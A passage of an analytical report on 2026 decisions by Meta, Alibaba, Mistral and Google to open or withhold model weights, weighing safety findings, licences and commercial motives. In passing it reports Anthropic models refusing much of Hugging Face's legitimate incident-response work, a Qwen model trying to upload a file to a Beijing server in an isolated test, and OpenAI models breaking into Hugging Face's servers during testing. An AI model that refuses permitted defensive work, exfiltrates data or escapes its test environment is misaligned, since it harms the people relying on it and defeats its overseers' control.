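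Meta launched Muse Spark, the first model from Wang's lab, on its website and in its app on 8 April 2026. Meta gave no reason in its launch post for keeping the weights private. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) reports that Zuckerberg promised on Threads, Meta's social network, that the Muse family would include new open-source models.

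Three weeks later Meta published findings that could have justified keeping the model closed. Its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated 28 April, rates the model "high risk" for chemical and biological weapons before safeguards. Muse Spark had scored well above human experts on some tests of biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting, and Meta could not rule out that, without safeguards, the model would substantially help someone carry out a catastrophic attack. With safeguards in place, Meta lowered the rating to "moderate or lower" and deployed the model.

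The concern did not extend to cyberattacks, where Meta rated Muse Spark's risk as moderate or lower. The model solved 65.4 percent of the challenges in Cybench, a set of hacking exercises. Anthropic had reported 93.0 percent for Claude Opus 4.6.

Meta's safeguards against biological and chemical misuse included a model trained to refuse dangerous requests and, in the hosted service, systems to detect persistent misuse and track suspicious activity over time. The service's safeguards would not work on downloaded weights. Meta also did not test malicious fine-tuning, because it assumed that users would not have the weights. The April assessment therefore supported only the hosted release. Meta promised to publish further reports if it released the model in a substantially different way.

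The same report weakens the case for secrecy, because Meta also ran its most sensitive tests on three open-weight models. These tests covered practical obstacles an attacker would face in acquiring, producing and delivering a weapon. One of the open models, which Meta does not name, did best of the three on every test.

| Test | Muse Spark | Best open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical threats | 66.7 | 53.3 |
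| Biological threats | 50.0 | 56.3 |
| Operational execution | 92.0 | 92.0 |

Muse Spark was ahead only in chemistry. Publishing its weights would have added some marginal risk there and little in the other two areas, as far as these tests can measure. So Meta had a real safety concern about Muse Spark in April 2026, but the concern was less specific to that model than the "high risk" rating suggests. Meta also did not give it in the launch post as the reason for keeping the weights.

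### A small open model and a promise

Meta returned to open weights on 10 August 2026 with the 30-billion-parameter Muse Glimmer, 16 months after Scout and Maverick. Hugging Face lists its licence as Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that lets anyone use, change and sell the software. SiliconANGLE's *Meta releases open-source Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters* (2026) reports that Meta compressed the model from about 55 gigabytes to under 20, so it runs on a personal computer with one consumer graphics card. In Meta's tests, Glimmer beat open models of similar size from Google and Alibaba on half of about two dozen benchmarks. Meta trained Glimmer on data from its closed Muse Spark models, so, as with Llama 4, it released the student model but not the teacher.

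On the same day, Zuckerberg published *The Future is for Everyone*, the essay that calls a balance of power the foundation of safety. He warned against letting a few companies, institutions or governments control superintelligence, and announced that developers would also get access to a stronger model, Muse Spark 1.2. ABC News' *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes open-source approach on AI as Meta releases latest model* (2026) did not specify what kind of access he meant, but the analyst firm Constellation Research, in *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model*, understood it as a promise of open weights. According to Lambert, Wang had also said Meta was preparing to open version 1.2.

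Meta released Muse Spark 1.3 on 2 September. At the time, it still planned to publish the weights of version 1.2 but had not decided whether to publish those of 1.3 (Constantin, 2026, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*). Wang called version 1.3 Meta's biggest jump in performance so far and said it was ahead of every current Chinese model.

Later that month Zuckerberg criticised other laboratories on the Sources podcast for "training more advanced models, and then not even releasing them", which he called "quite dangerous". Meta had done the same with Behemoth, although that model was reportedly a disappointment. In the same interview he acknowledged that some of Meta's work is closed. In his 2024 letter he had treated published weights as the way to spread power, but by September 2026 he was arguing for wide access to AI in general, which The Next Web observed now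 came through a Meta product.

He also said that Meta's next large model, codenamed Watermelon, would ship soon, and that its initial training was significantly more advanced. Watermelon was probably the model Meta launched in October as Muse Wonder.

### October 2026: Wonder closed, Spark open

Meta released its strongest models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, on 12 October and kept both closed. Developers can build on Muse Wonder through the API, but only subscribers to the coding product Muse Code can use Muse Wonder Full, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full*. Fried (2026), in *Meta unveils new frontier-class AI models to compete with OpenAI, Anthropic*, called the models an important test of Meta's investments in AI. Lambert placed them behind only Anthropic's Opus 5.5 on traditional benchmarks, level with the leading models of OpenAI and Google.

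On 15 October Meta published version 1.2 as Muse Spark Open, as it had promised. The position as of 17 October 2026 was as follows.

| First shown | Model | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | Open |
| April 2025 | Llama 4 Scout and Maverick | Open |
| April 2025 | Llama 4 Behemoth | Never released |
| April 2026 | Muse Spark | Closed |
| August 2026 | Muse Spark 1.2 | Open since 15 October, as Muse Spark Open |
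| August 2026 | Muse Glimmer | Open |
| September 2026 | Muse Spark 1.3 | Closed |
| October 2026 | Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full | Closed |

Before publishing version 1.2, Meta trained it further to resist misuse when it runs without the filters and monitoring of Meta's service. This only partly addresses the problem that the April report had left open, because the training makes the model better at refusing, and fine-tuning can remove refusals. Anyone with enough hardware can easily fine-tune Muse Spark Open, since TorchTitan, a free training toolkit, supported it from the first day, as PyTorch announced. The model card, the document that accompanies the weights, recommends adding further guardrails, but attackers won't add them.

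Meta said that Muse Spark Open met the release thresholds of its safety framework, citing detailed results in the model card and promising a full evaluation report soon. The most important question is whether Meta tested the model after malicious fine-tuning this time. Without such a test, meeting the thresholds shows only that the model is safe before outsiders modify it.

Size does not fully explain which Muse models Meta opened. PyTorch notes that Muse Spark Open has the same pretrained base model as Muse Spark 1.3, which Meta kept closed, so the two should be the same size and differ only in later training. A well-equipped team that downloads Muse Spark Open therefore starts with the same base Meta had for version 1.3 and lacks only Meta's data and methods for the later training. Matching Muse Wonder would be harder because it uses a larger base model that nobody outside Meta has.

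Competition fits the pattern better. Riley (2026) reports in *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work* that Muse Spark Open scored 76.4 on the coding test Terminal-Bench 2.1 in Meta's own comparison, behind the Chinese open model Kimi K3, which scored 85, and two others. Muse Spark Open led all the models Meta listed on MCP-Atlas, a test of software tool use, and was far ahead of other American open models. Lambert judged it weaker overall than Kimi K3 and another Chinese open model, GLM-5.3. If Wang was right about version 1.3, Meta published a version that Chinese open models had already overtaken while withholding one that was still ahead of them.

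A developer that cared only about marginal risk would keep about the same models closed as one that cared only about revenue. Releasing a model that is behind its open rivals adds little danger, and it gives up little revenue because few customers pay a premium for a model they can match for free.

### The licence of Muse Spark Open

The licence gives more information about revenue. Meta wrote a new one, the Muse Model License, and described its commercial terms as limited. Developers pay nothing to adapt the model or build it into their own software, according to Riley, but products that use it must display a "Built with Muse Spark Open" label. The licence forbids military use and use in critical infrastructure.

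The two published summaries differ on which companies must negotiate with Meta. Riley describes a limit on companies that sell the model as a hosted service and have more than $20 million in gross revenue over 12 months. Lambert gives the limit as $20 million a month across a company's entire business, which is twelve times as high. A hosting company with $100 million in annual revenue would need a separate agreement under Riley's account but not under Lambert's. Both accounts suggest the same purpose, since Lambert explains that other developers of open models use such limits to get a share of the revenue when companies resell access.

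The Llama 3.1 licence required a separate agreement only from companies whose products had more than 700 million monthly users. This applied to a handful of Meta's largest rivals but not to ordinary hosting companies. The new limit instead affects businesses that would compete with Meta's own API. Several of them, including Together AI and Fireworks AI, offered Muse Spark Open from the first day as Meta's partners. In 2024 Zuckerberg wrote that open release did not undercut Meta's revenue, but Meta did not yet have the revenue that the 2026 licence protects.

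Muse Glimmer has no such limit. The terms get stricter as the Muse models get stronger. Glimmer has a standard open-source licence, Muse Spark Open has a licence with restrictions, and Muse Wonder's weights are not released. The ban on military use is limited as a safety measure because it restrains only people who respect licences, and Lambert expects Meta to pursue only the most serious violations.

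The licence also covers the model's outputs and any models derived from it, and Lambert thinks this leaves it unclear whether developers can safely use those outputs as training data. These terms are in tension with Zuckerberg's defence of distillation in August, when he wrote that "you can learn from anything you can observe" and urged the American government not to restrict the practice.

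## Alibaba: a closed Max tier, opened once and closed again

Alibaba kept its largest models closed from early on, whereas Meta began with an open flagship and closed its later ones. Alibaba sells hosted access to its largest models under the name Max and publishes smaller Qwen models for download. Its only exception was Qwen3.8-Max, whose weights it published in August 2026. In November it launched Qwen4-Max without publishing the weights. Both models are described as having 2.4 trillion parameters.

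### The Max line before August 2026

The split between open and closed models dates from Qwen's first generation. According to *2.4T参数，Qwen 3.8模型开源，国产超大模型架构走向趋同*, from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, Qwen distinguished in 2024 between its large open model, Qwen-72B, and a large closed one. It then offered Qwen-Max-0428 only through its chat service and API. Alibaba did the same with Qwen2.5-Max in January 2025 and compared it with the open Qwen2.5-72B.

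Qwen3-Max followed in September 2025. The Decoder reported that it was Alibaba's largest model at the time, with more than a trillion parameters, and that it was available only through Qwen Chat and Alibaba's cloud. The largest open model Alibaba released alongside it, Qwen3-VL-235B-A22B, had 235 billion parameters, less than a quarter as many.

Qwen3.7-Max, a text-only model for coding and scientific work, was closed too. The 3.7 generation may not have included a large open model. When Qwen later introduced the open Qwen3.8 model, it said developers had widely adopted the Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.6 series but did not mention 3.7.

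| Launched | Max model | Total parameters | Weights | Open models beside it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Qwen2.5-Max | – | Closed | Qwen2.5-72B |
| September 2025 | Qwen3-Max | Over 1 trillion | Closed | Qwen3-VL, 235 billion |
| 2026 | Qwen3.7-Max | – | Closed | Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.6 series |
| August 2026 | Qwen3.8-Max | 2.4 trillion | Open since 12–13 August | Qwen3.8-27B |
| November 2026 | Qwen4-Max | 2.4 trillion, plus 328 billion for lookup | Closed | Qwen4-35B-A3B, since 4 December |

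Qwen3.8-Max was the only Max model before Qwen4-Max to have open weights, but some news coverage gives a different impression. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) contrasts the model's closed weights with "earlier Qwen flagships", as if Alibaba had usually opened them. DeepLearning.AI's *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power* dates the closed weights of top-tier Qwen models to late 2025, but Qwen2.5-Max was already closed in January of that year. The confusion probably comes from the word "flagship". Alibaba has often released and heavily promoted the best open model of a generation, and people reasonably call that model a flagship even when a larger Max model exists. Alibaba normally kept the largest model closed, and it returned to that practice in November 2026.

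### The release of Qwen3.8-Max

Alibaba previewed Qwen3.8 at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026 and promised open weights from the start. It described the model as second only to Anthropic's Fable 5 but showed no benchmark results to support this (Constantin, 2026, *Alibaba says Qwen3.8 is the world's No.2 AI model*). The preview came days after Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3, and Fortune (2026) presented Qwen3.8-Max as a challenger to it.

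On 3 August Alibaba (2026) launched the hosted model and scheduled the weights for the following week. Qwen published them late on 12 August, Beijing time, which is why some reports say 13 August. At 2.4 trillion parameters, the model was smaller than Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter open model that Moonshot had published about two weeks earlier.

At one byte per parameter, the model's weights fill about 2,400 gigabytes, and 华尔街见闻 reports that users need at least two servers with the newest Nvidia or AMD chips. Compressing each parameter to half a byte reduces the weights to about 1,200 gigabytes, which fits on one server. Such a server is too expensive for most individuals, but not for a university, a mid-sized company or a criminal group with money to rent machines.

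The model Alibaba opened, Qwen3.8-Max, was also much stronger than Qwen3.7-Max, the last one it had kept closed. Qwen3.8-Max scored higher on every test in Qwen's own comparison, and the largest gains were in long tasks that involve using software tools.

| Test | Qwen3.7-Max (closed) | Qwen3.8-Max (opened) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE 1.1 (software engineering) | 21.6 | 56.6 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 74.5 | 86.6 |
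| PaperBench (reproducing research papers) | 64.8 | 93.0 |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 92.4 | 92.6 |

None of these tests measures how much a model would help with an attack, though skill at software engineering is useful for finding and exploiting flaws. If Alibaba had closed Qwen3.7-Max because it was too capable to release, it should have closed Qwen3.8-Max as well. Alibaba could still have judged that releasing Qwen3.8-Max added little marginal risk, since Kimi K3, also an open model, was already public. DeepLearning.AI's *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* reports that independent evaluations at launch placed Kimi K3 ahead of Qwen3.8-Max in overall intelligence.

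### What the published version lacks

The published model lacks the hosted version's image input, built-in tools and option to answer without reasoning first, though users can choose among three levels of reasoning effort. Its context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, is also smaller. Qwen lists 262,144 tokens for the published model and a default of one million for the hosted one.

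The difference in context length is smaller than DeepLearning.AI suggests when it describes the million-token window as missing from the weights. Qwen says users can extend the published model to 1,010,000 tokens themselves. They can also connect their own tools. Image input is harder to add, because a developer would have to train the model to process pictures.

These omissions protect income more than they protect the public. Someone who wants help writing code for a cyberattack loses little if the model cannot read images or give a quick answer. Image input might help an untrained person troubleshoot laboratory work from photographs, so leaving it out could slightly lower the risk in biology. But Qwen presents it only as an extra feature of the hosted service. 华尔街见闻 calls this a common pattern among developers of open models, who keep an enhanced version in the cloud so they still have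 something to sell.

Alibaba released the small model of the same generation, Qwen3.8-27B, on more generous terms, with its full capabilities and under Apache 2.0, the same standard licence Meta used for Muse Glimmer.

### The licence

Alibaba wrote the Qwen3.8-Max License for the Max weights. It lets people use, modify, host and share the model, and sell products derived from it, but sets two conditions for large businesses. A commercial product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, must display the model's name prominently. A company that sells access to models as a service, or sells an AI work assistant, needs a separate licence from Qwen before commercial use if its corporate group has taken in more than $50 million over 12 consecutive months.

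A games company that earns $25 million a month from a game that uses the model to write dialogue has to show the model's name but needs no further permission. A hosting company with $60 million in annual revenue needs permission, although it earns only a fifth as much. Because the second limit counts the revenue of the whole group, a big cloud provider would have to negotiate even for a tiny Qwen service.

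The limits therefore fall mostly on companies that would compete with Alibaba's own cloud. Those in Meta's later licence for Muse Spark Open likewise fell mostly on competitors to Meta's API. Moonshot set similar conditions for Kimi K3, with different thresholds.

### The September snapshot

On 2 September, about three weeks after the weights came out, Alibaba released an improved version, Qwen3.8-Max-0902. The company had trained the model further for coding and office work, and reported that the model's score on a front-end programming ranking rose 22 points to 1,691, which put it first. TechNode's *Alibaba upgrades Qwen3.8-Max with a new 0902 snapshot* (2026) describes the new version as available through Alibaba's services and API, and does not mention a download.

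Alibaba appears never to have published this version. *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (Park, 2026), a Korean-language analysis written on 17 November, still lists the August file as the open weights of Qwen3.8-Max. The public had the weights of the newest Max model for only about 20 days before Alibaba released a newer hosted version.

### Qwen4-Max

Alibaba opened a limited preview of Qwen4-Max on 11 November 2026 and launched the model on 16 November. Customers can use it in Alibaba's apps or through its cloud API. According to Stan, the API costs $1.50 per million input tokens and $4.50 per million output tokens.

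The model's main network has 2.4 trillion parameters, of which 71 billion are active for each token. Alibaba added another 328 billion for what it calls N-gram embedding. An n-gram is a short run of consecutive tokens, such as a common phrase. Near the start of the network, the model looks up stored numbers for the local n-gram and adds them to what it has computed so far. Deutscher (2026), in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max with training, attention optimizations*, compares these parameters to a cache, which stores results so the model doesn't have to compute them again. The added parameters take up memory but require almost no arithmetic, because the model reads only a small part of them at a time.

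Alibaba did not announce that it would keep Qwen4-Max closed for good. As Park notes, Alibaba's launch post did not mention the Max weights and ended with a promise to open smaller models built with the same generation of training methods. 钛媒体's Chinese launch notice, *阿里正式发布Qwen4*, refers to small and medium sizes that Alibaba would release one after another. In August, by contrast, Alibaba had given a release date for the Max weights on the day it launched the hosted model.

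For 18 days there was no open Qwen4 model of any size. On 4 December Alibaba released the first, Qwen4-35B-A3B, under Apache 2.0. Faisal (2026), in *Alibaba Open-Sources Qwen4-35B-A3B, the First Open Qwen 4 Model*, reports that it has about 35 billion main parameters, 3.8 billion of them active, and about 56 billion in total, including the N-gram parameters and a component that speeds up generation. It accepts images and video and has a million-token context window, two features that Alibaba left out of the far larger open Qwen3.8 model.

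As of 4 December, Qwen4-35B-A3B was the only Qwen4 size with open weights. Qwen4-Max is nearly 70 times as large, counting only main parameters. More open sizes should narrow that gap. The related coverage in EconoTimes' *Alibaba Says Qwen4-Max Outscored Claude and Kimi in Coding Tests* (2026) mentions an earlier Alibaba roadmap that also listed Flash and Plus models and a 27-billion-parameter model for local use.

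### No stated reason

None of the launch coverage reports Alibaba giving a reason for withholding the weights. Alibaba did say that it kept training data on defensive security, such as finding and repairing software flaws, but removed data meant to improve attack skills. It also said it added safety training to reduce chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. EconoTimes mentions concern about cyberattacks using open-weight models as context for these protections.

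The safety work is weak evidence that the same concern led Alibaba to close the model. Removing attack data before training also helps protect a model whose weights are public, so a developer preparing an open release would have good reason to do the same.

The most public complaint about a Qwen model that autumn also involved a model much smaller than Max. In October the AI company Cohere said the open Qwen3.8-Flash-Next had tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing during a test in an isolated environment. Constantin (2026) puts that model at 125 billion parameters in *Qwen4's architecture is here early, firing 6B parameters out of 125B*, about a twentieth of the Max model's total. Closing only the Max model would not address the Cohere incident, if that was what Alibaba was responding to.

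According to Faisal, DeepSeek said on 3 December, the day before Alibaba opened its small Qwen4 model, that it might stop publishing its most powerful models because of safety fears. Alibaba has not said why it kept its best model closed in November. It may have had the same worry, or may simply have wanted customers to pay for the model.

### The same size, opposite decisions

Qwen3.8-Max and Qwen4-Max come close to a natural experiment on size. Alibaba launched them within four months of each other with the same headline parameter count, but released the weights of only one.

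| | Qwen3.8-Max | Qwen4-Max |
|---|---|---|
| Launched | 3 August 2026 | 16 November 2026 |
| Weights | Open | Closed as of 4 December |
| Main parameters | 2.4 trillion | 2.4 trillion |
| N-gram parameters | – | 328 billion |
| Active parameters | 95 billion | 71 billion |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | 56.6 | 75.7 |

A fixed limit on active parameters cannot explain why Alibaba opened Qwen3.8-Max but kept Qwen4-Max closed, because Qwen3.8-Max has more active parameters (95 billion) than Qwen4-Max (71 billion).

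A size limit is slightly more plausible if it applied to total parameters. With the N-gram parameters included, Qwen4-Max has about 2.73 trillion, roughly 14 percent more than Qwen3.8-Max, so a limit of 2.5 trillion would separate the two. But Qwen3-Max stayed closed with little more than a trillion parameters, well below that limit. For a limit to explain all three decisions, Alibaba would have had to raise it in 2026 and happen to set it between two models of nearly the same size. Alibaba much more likely did not decide by parameter count.

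The September snapshot supports this. Further training normally doesn't change the number of parameters, so Qwen3.8-Max-0902 should be the same size as the open August version. Alibaba appears to have kept the September version closed, and the main known difference is that it was newer and better at coding.

A limit set in training compute could still have fallen between Qwen3.8-Max and Qwen4-Max. The 6ND formula gives about 5.7 × 10¹¹ operations per training token for Qwen3.8-Max and 4.3 × 10¹¹ for Qwen4-Max, so Qwen4-Max would have needed about a third more tokens to reach the same compute. Alibaba published a graph of Qwen4-Max's training run, but Park points out that the horizontal axis shows only the percentage completed, so outsiders cannot tell how many tokens the model used.

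A limit on capability could also explain why Alibaba kept Qwen4-Max closed. Alibaba reported a score of 75.7 on DeepSWE 1.1 for Qwen4-Max, 19 points above the August score for Qwen3.8-Max, though the test set-ups may have differed. But Qwen3.7-Max was closed despite being weaker than the open Qwen3.8-Max, so a single capability limit does not fit the whole series unless Alibaba changed its policy in between.

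Alibaba may well have changed its policy between August and November, which is the main weakness of comparing the two decisions. By November it had a better model, rivals had released new ones, and the public argument about open weights and cyberattacks had intensified. Two decisions are too few to separate the effects of these changes. The August release could have been a one-time answer to Kimi K3, or Alibaba could have meant to open every Max model and then reconsidered. It could also still publish Qwen4-Max, in which case the two decisions would differ only in timing.

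The comparison also concerns how Alibaba chose, not whether larger models are more dangerous. Alibaba's tests of the two base models, taken before any later training, are more useful for the second question. They measured the average number of bits each model needed to predict one byte of text, so lower is better. On texts about factual knowledge, Qwen4-Max needed 0.486 bits, 13 percent fewer than Qwen3.8-Max's 0.560. Across all four subject areas tested, Qwen4-Max improved by about 5 to 13 percent with a quarter fewer active parameters. These are Alibaba's own tests of general ability and do not measure dangerous capability directly. But if a developer had judged 2.4 trillion parameters safe to publish in August, that parameter count would have been an outdated measure by November.

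## Mistral and Google: a changing line and a separate open family

Mistral moved in the opposite direction from Meta. It kept its first Large model closed in February 2024. It later kept a middle-sized model closed, then opened a much larger one. On 29 October 2026 it published the weights of Mistral Large 4, the biggest model it had built. Google publishes its Gemma models and keeps the larger Gemini models closed, but it is debatable whether the two are one family.

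### Mistral's releases from 2024 to 2026

Mistral's *Changelog* presents Mistral Large as the company's new flagship on 26 February 2024. On the same day, Mistral renamed two older downloadable models in its API so that their names began with "open-". Mistral Large, the Medium model and a new Small model did not get the prefix. *Mistral Large*, a summary on the training site DAIR.AI Academy, describes Large as closed-weight and ranks it second to GPT-4 among models sold through an API at the time. Mistral seems to have started with a free range and a paid range that included a small model.

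Mistral Large 2 followed in July 2024, one day after Llama 3.1 405B. Mistral published its 123 billion parameters for research and non-commercial use, and businesses had to use the paid API, as the programmer Willison noted in *Mistral Large 2*. In Mistral's own tests, the model beat Llama 3.1 405B on code and mathematics with less than a third of the parameters.

Mistral went back to closed weights with Medium 3 in May 2025. Willison, in *Medium is the new large*, pointed out that customers could still run the model on their own machines if they had at least four GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing. This unusual arrangement is somewhere between hosted access and open weights, because only paying customers have a copy of the model.

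Large 3 came out in December 2025 with 675 billion total parameters, 41 billion of them active. The Decoder's *Paris-based Mistral releases Large 3, a major new open-source AI model* reports that Mistral released it under Apache 2.0, alongside three small models of 3, 8 and 14 billion parameters.

| Released | Model | Total parameters | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | Mistral Large | – | Closed |
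| July 2024 | Large 2 | 123 billion | Open, non-commercial licence |
| May 2025 | Medium 3 | – | Closed, but customers could host it themselves |
| December 2025 | Large 3 | 675 billion | Open, Apache 2.0 |
| March 2026 | Small 4 | 119 billion | Open, Apache 2.0 |
| April 2026 | Medium 3.5 | – | Open, modified MIT licence |
| October 2026 | Large 4 | 1 trillion | Open since 29 October, Mistral's own licence |

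Mistral has explained its open releases more fully than its closed ones. When it launched Large 3, it promised results as good as those of closed models with the transparency and control of open ones. *Mistral closes in on Big AI rivals*, a news article on the launch, quotes the company as not wanting AI to "be controlled by only a couple of big labs". In Axios' *Mistral debuts its first reasoning models* (2025), Anjney Midha, an investor on Mistral's board, called open source the company's key selling point, more important even than being European. He said this a month after Mistral had closed Medium 3, a decision the changelog does not explain.

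### A closed Medium and an open Large

Medium 3.5 is the only new Medium model in the changelog for 2026 up to late October, and it is open. But for almost five months before its release, from December 2025 to April 2026, Mistral's largest model was open while the 2025 Medium models apparently stayed closed.

Mistral did not disclose the size of Medium 3, but the hardware gives a rough upper limit. Four chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each can hold about 320 billion parameters at one byte per parameter. That is less than half of Large 3's total, so Medium 3 was very probably the smaller model.

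Under a safety rule based on size, Mistral would have opened Medium 3 and closed Large 3, the opposite of what it did. Medium 3 could in principle have been the more dangerous model, but then size would have been the wrong criterion.

A commercial explanation is easier to find. Medium 3 can run on four GPUs, which many companies can afford, so publishing it would have let them use it without paying Mistral. Large 3 takes up about 675 gigabytes at one byte per parameter, slightly more than a server with eight 80-gigabyte chips can hold, so far fewer companies could have run it themselves. Mistral has not confirmed this explanation. It may instead have simply been protecting its newest model, since in May 2025 its latest Large model was six months old and Medium 3 was probably the best general model it had.

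### Large 4 between preview and publication

Mistral launched Large 4 on 6 October 2026 as a preview, available only through hosted access. Mistral described it as its largest and most capable model so far, with 1 trillion total parameters and 49 billion active ones. Some reports give 52 billion active parameters. *Mistral Large 4* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that the higher figure includes the layers at either end of the network, which convert tokens into numbers and back. Mistral trained the model from scratch in about two months on 4,000 Nvidia chips, according to *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk’, a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026).

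Mistral was already calling Large 4 an open-weight model. The French site Le Recul checked the claim three days after the launch. Its *Mistral Large 4* (2026) counted six uses of "open-weight" in the announcement, while Mistral's documentation still listed the weights and the licence as "Coming soon".

Mistral planned to publish the weights on 27 October, after about three weeks of testing. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Europe's Mistral launches Large 4 to challenge China's lead* that developers, security companies and government agencies would receive a version during that time with fewer restrictions and more cyber features than the public API. This was a staged release by audience, much like Z.AI's release of GLM-5.3, except that Mistral announced the publication date before the testing began. In 2019, Zhang had asked OpenAI for a fixed date. Setting one reassures people who fear that a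 temporary closure will become permanent, but it also makes it awkward for a developer to act on bad test results.

The model also changed during the test period because Mistral continued its reinforcement learning. According to Stanciuc's *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (2026), its score on the coding test Terminal-Bench 4.0 rose from 28 to 41 percent. Anyone who finished testing in the first week assessed a noticeably weaker model than the one the public received.

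Mistral published the weights on 29 October, two days later than planned. It reported that this version refused an average of 96.6 percent of malicious cyber requests from three public test sets, compared with about 95 percent for the preview, 94 for Kimi K3 and 51 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. Fine-tuning can still remove those refusals.

Cornelißen reports that, after the preview began, Mistral also found that Large 4 could make it easier to attack other people's systems. Mistral published the weights anyway. According to Cornelißen, it acknowledged the problem and intended to strengthen the safeguards over the following months. Mistral can do this for its hosted service, but people who run their own copy get the new safeguards only if they install a new version, and an attacker has no reason to install it.

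The best defence of that decision is that it probably added little risk. On Artificial Analysis's Cyber Index, which measures how well models find, reproduce and repair software flaws, Large 4 scored 51 percent, behind two other open models, MiMo-V2.6-Pro with 56 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with 57. Attackers who wanted a free model therefore already had at least two that did slightly better on this test. Mistral published these figures in its own announcement, although Pierre Stock, its vice-president of science, called Large 4 the best open model for cyber work in an interview for *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model* (Nolan, 2026).

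Mistral opened its largest model, Large 4, but it was also much weaker in general ability than the models Google and Anthropic were keeping closed. Cornelißen gives its score on Artificial Analysis's broader Intelligence Index as 26, against 32 for the leading open models in the comparison and 59 for Google's closed Gemini 4 Carbon.

The licence is stricter than the one for Large 3. People may use, modify, retrain and share Large 4, including for profit, but a company that sells hosted access to models needs a separate agreement with Mistral for any commercial use. A bank can run the model for its own staff, and a software company can build it into a product. Cornelißen notes that there is no revenue threshold, so even a two-person start-up needs Mistral's agreement before it sells API access. Meta's and Alibaba's licences for their large open models exempt small hosting companies.

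### Models that no vendor can switch off

Mistral's main argument for open weights in October was that customers should not depend on a model someone else can withdraw. Stock told Nolan that "business continuity" was the top request from customers in finance, manufacturing and healthcare. In June 2026, an American export-control directive forced Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for nearly three weeks. Stock said "it's impossible to cut off access" like that once a model's weights are public.

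Ordinary product changes can have the same effect on customers. In a changelog entry dated 29 September 2026, Mistral said it would retire OCR 4.0, a hosted model for reading documents, the next day. Customers could move to version 4.1 at the same price, but a company that had tuned its systems to the old version had to adjust them quickly.

Mistral makes a stronger version of this argument about cyber defence. Guillaume Lample, its chief scientist, told Ortiz (2026), in *Why Mistral's 1T model is a hedge against lock-in*, that defenders now rely on models so heavily that they can't risk a model disappearing or being "too limited", meaning that it refuses requests. Nolan describes a case from July, when OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's servers during testing. Hugging Face's staff tried to respond with Anthropic's Opus and Fable, but the models' safety guardrails made them refuse much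 of the work, so the team switched to an open model from Z.AI.

The Hugging Face case is good evidence that defenders need open models, but weaker evidence that they needed this one, since a suitable open model already existed. Stock answers that Chinese models may come under export controls too, and that a developer could alter a model to leak a company's secrets. These worries are reasonable for a bank or a ministry, although Mistral itself sells access to Z.AI's GLM-5.3 through its API.

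Customers can also sometimes keep access to a model without its weights being published. Under the Medium 3 arrangement, a customer could run a private copy that Mistral could not easily switch off. This would suit a large bank, but it would not have helped Hugging Face's team, who needed a replacement in the middle of an incident, and it does little for small organisations that can't negotiate a contract.

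Stock's point about access also applies to attackers. Nobody can recall published weights, which is a reason to close a flagship on safety grounds, but Mistral presents it as a benefit. Which view is right depends on who gains more from permanent access. Mistral has a fair case in cybersecurity, where thousands of companies have to find and fix flaws in their own software. The case would be much harder to make for a model that could help with biological weapons, because few legitimate users would need uninterrupted access to that ability.

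### Gemma beside Gemini

Google has separated its open and closed models more consistently than Mistral. Google DeepMind's product page, *Gemma*, describes Gemma as a collection of lightweight open models "built from the same technology" as Gemini, and lists the two separately. Gemma has had four generations, and Doolpa's *Google Releases Gemma 4* (2026) gives release dates for the first three.

| Released | Open model | Largest size | Leading closed Gemini at the time |
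|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | Gemma 1 | 7 billion | Gemini 1.0 Ultra |
| June 2024 | Gemma 2 | 27 billion | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
| March 2025 | Gemma 3 | 27 billion | Gemini 2.0 Pro, then 2.5 Pro |
| April 2026 | Gemma 4 | 31 billion | Gemini 3 |

Google does not publish the parameter counts of its large Gemini models, so nobody outside the company can calculate how much bigger they are.

Gemma 4 appears to have still been the newest Gemma generation in early December 2026, although Google had by then moved on to Gemini 4. Razzaq (2026), in *Google DeepMind Releases CellGemma, an Open Model for Cell Drug Response*, reports that Google DeepMind built CellGemma, which predicts how cells react to drugs, on Gemma 4. Mohta and Golden (2026), in *Introducing MedGemma 2*, announced another specialised Google model the same week, for clinical tools.

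Gemma is widely used. Google's launch post, *Gemma 4*, puts downloads of all generations at over 400 million by April 2026, and Farabet and Lacombe (2026) report in *Inside the Gemmaverse* that the total passed one billion in August.

With Gemma 4, Google also replaced its own licence with Apache 2.0. The Decoder's *Google's Gemma 4 is now available with Apache 2.0 licensing* notes that earlier generations had more restrictive terms. Google attributed the change to feedback from developers and said the new licence would give developers complete control over their data, infrastructure and models. Six months later, Mistral moved to more restrictive terms with Large 4. Google could offer permissive terms because it was licensing a 31-billion-parameter model and keeping its strongest models to itself, whereas Mistral had published the best model it had to sell.

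Gemma has improved despite the size limit. The largest Gemma 4 model has only 4 billion more parameters than the largest Gemma 3 model, but the score on the GPQA Diamond science questions nearly doubled, from 42.4 to 84.3 percent, according to The Decoder. Part of the gain comes from the newer model reasoning at length before answering. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google's best closed model in March 2025, scored 84.0 percent.

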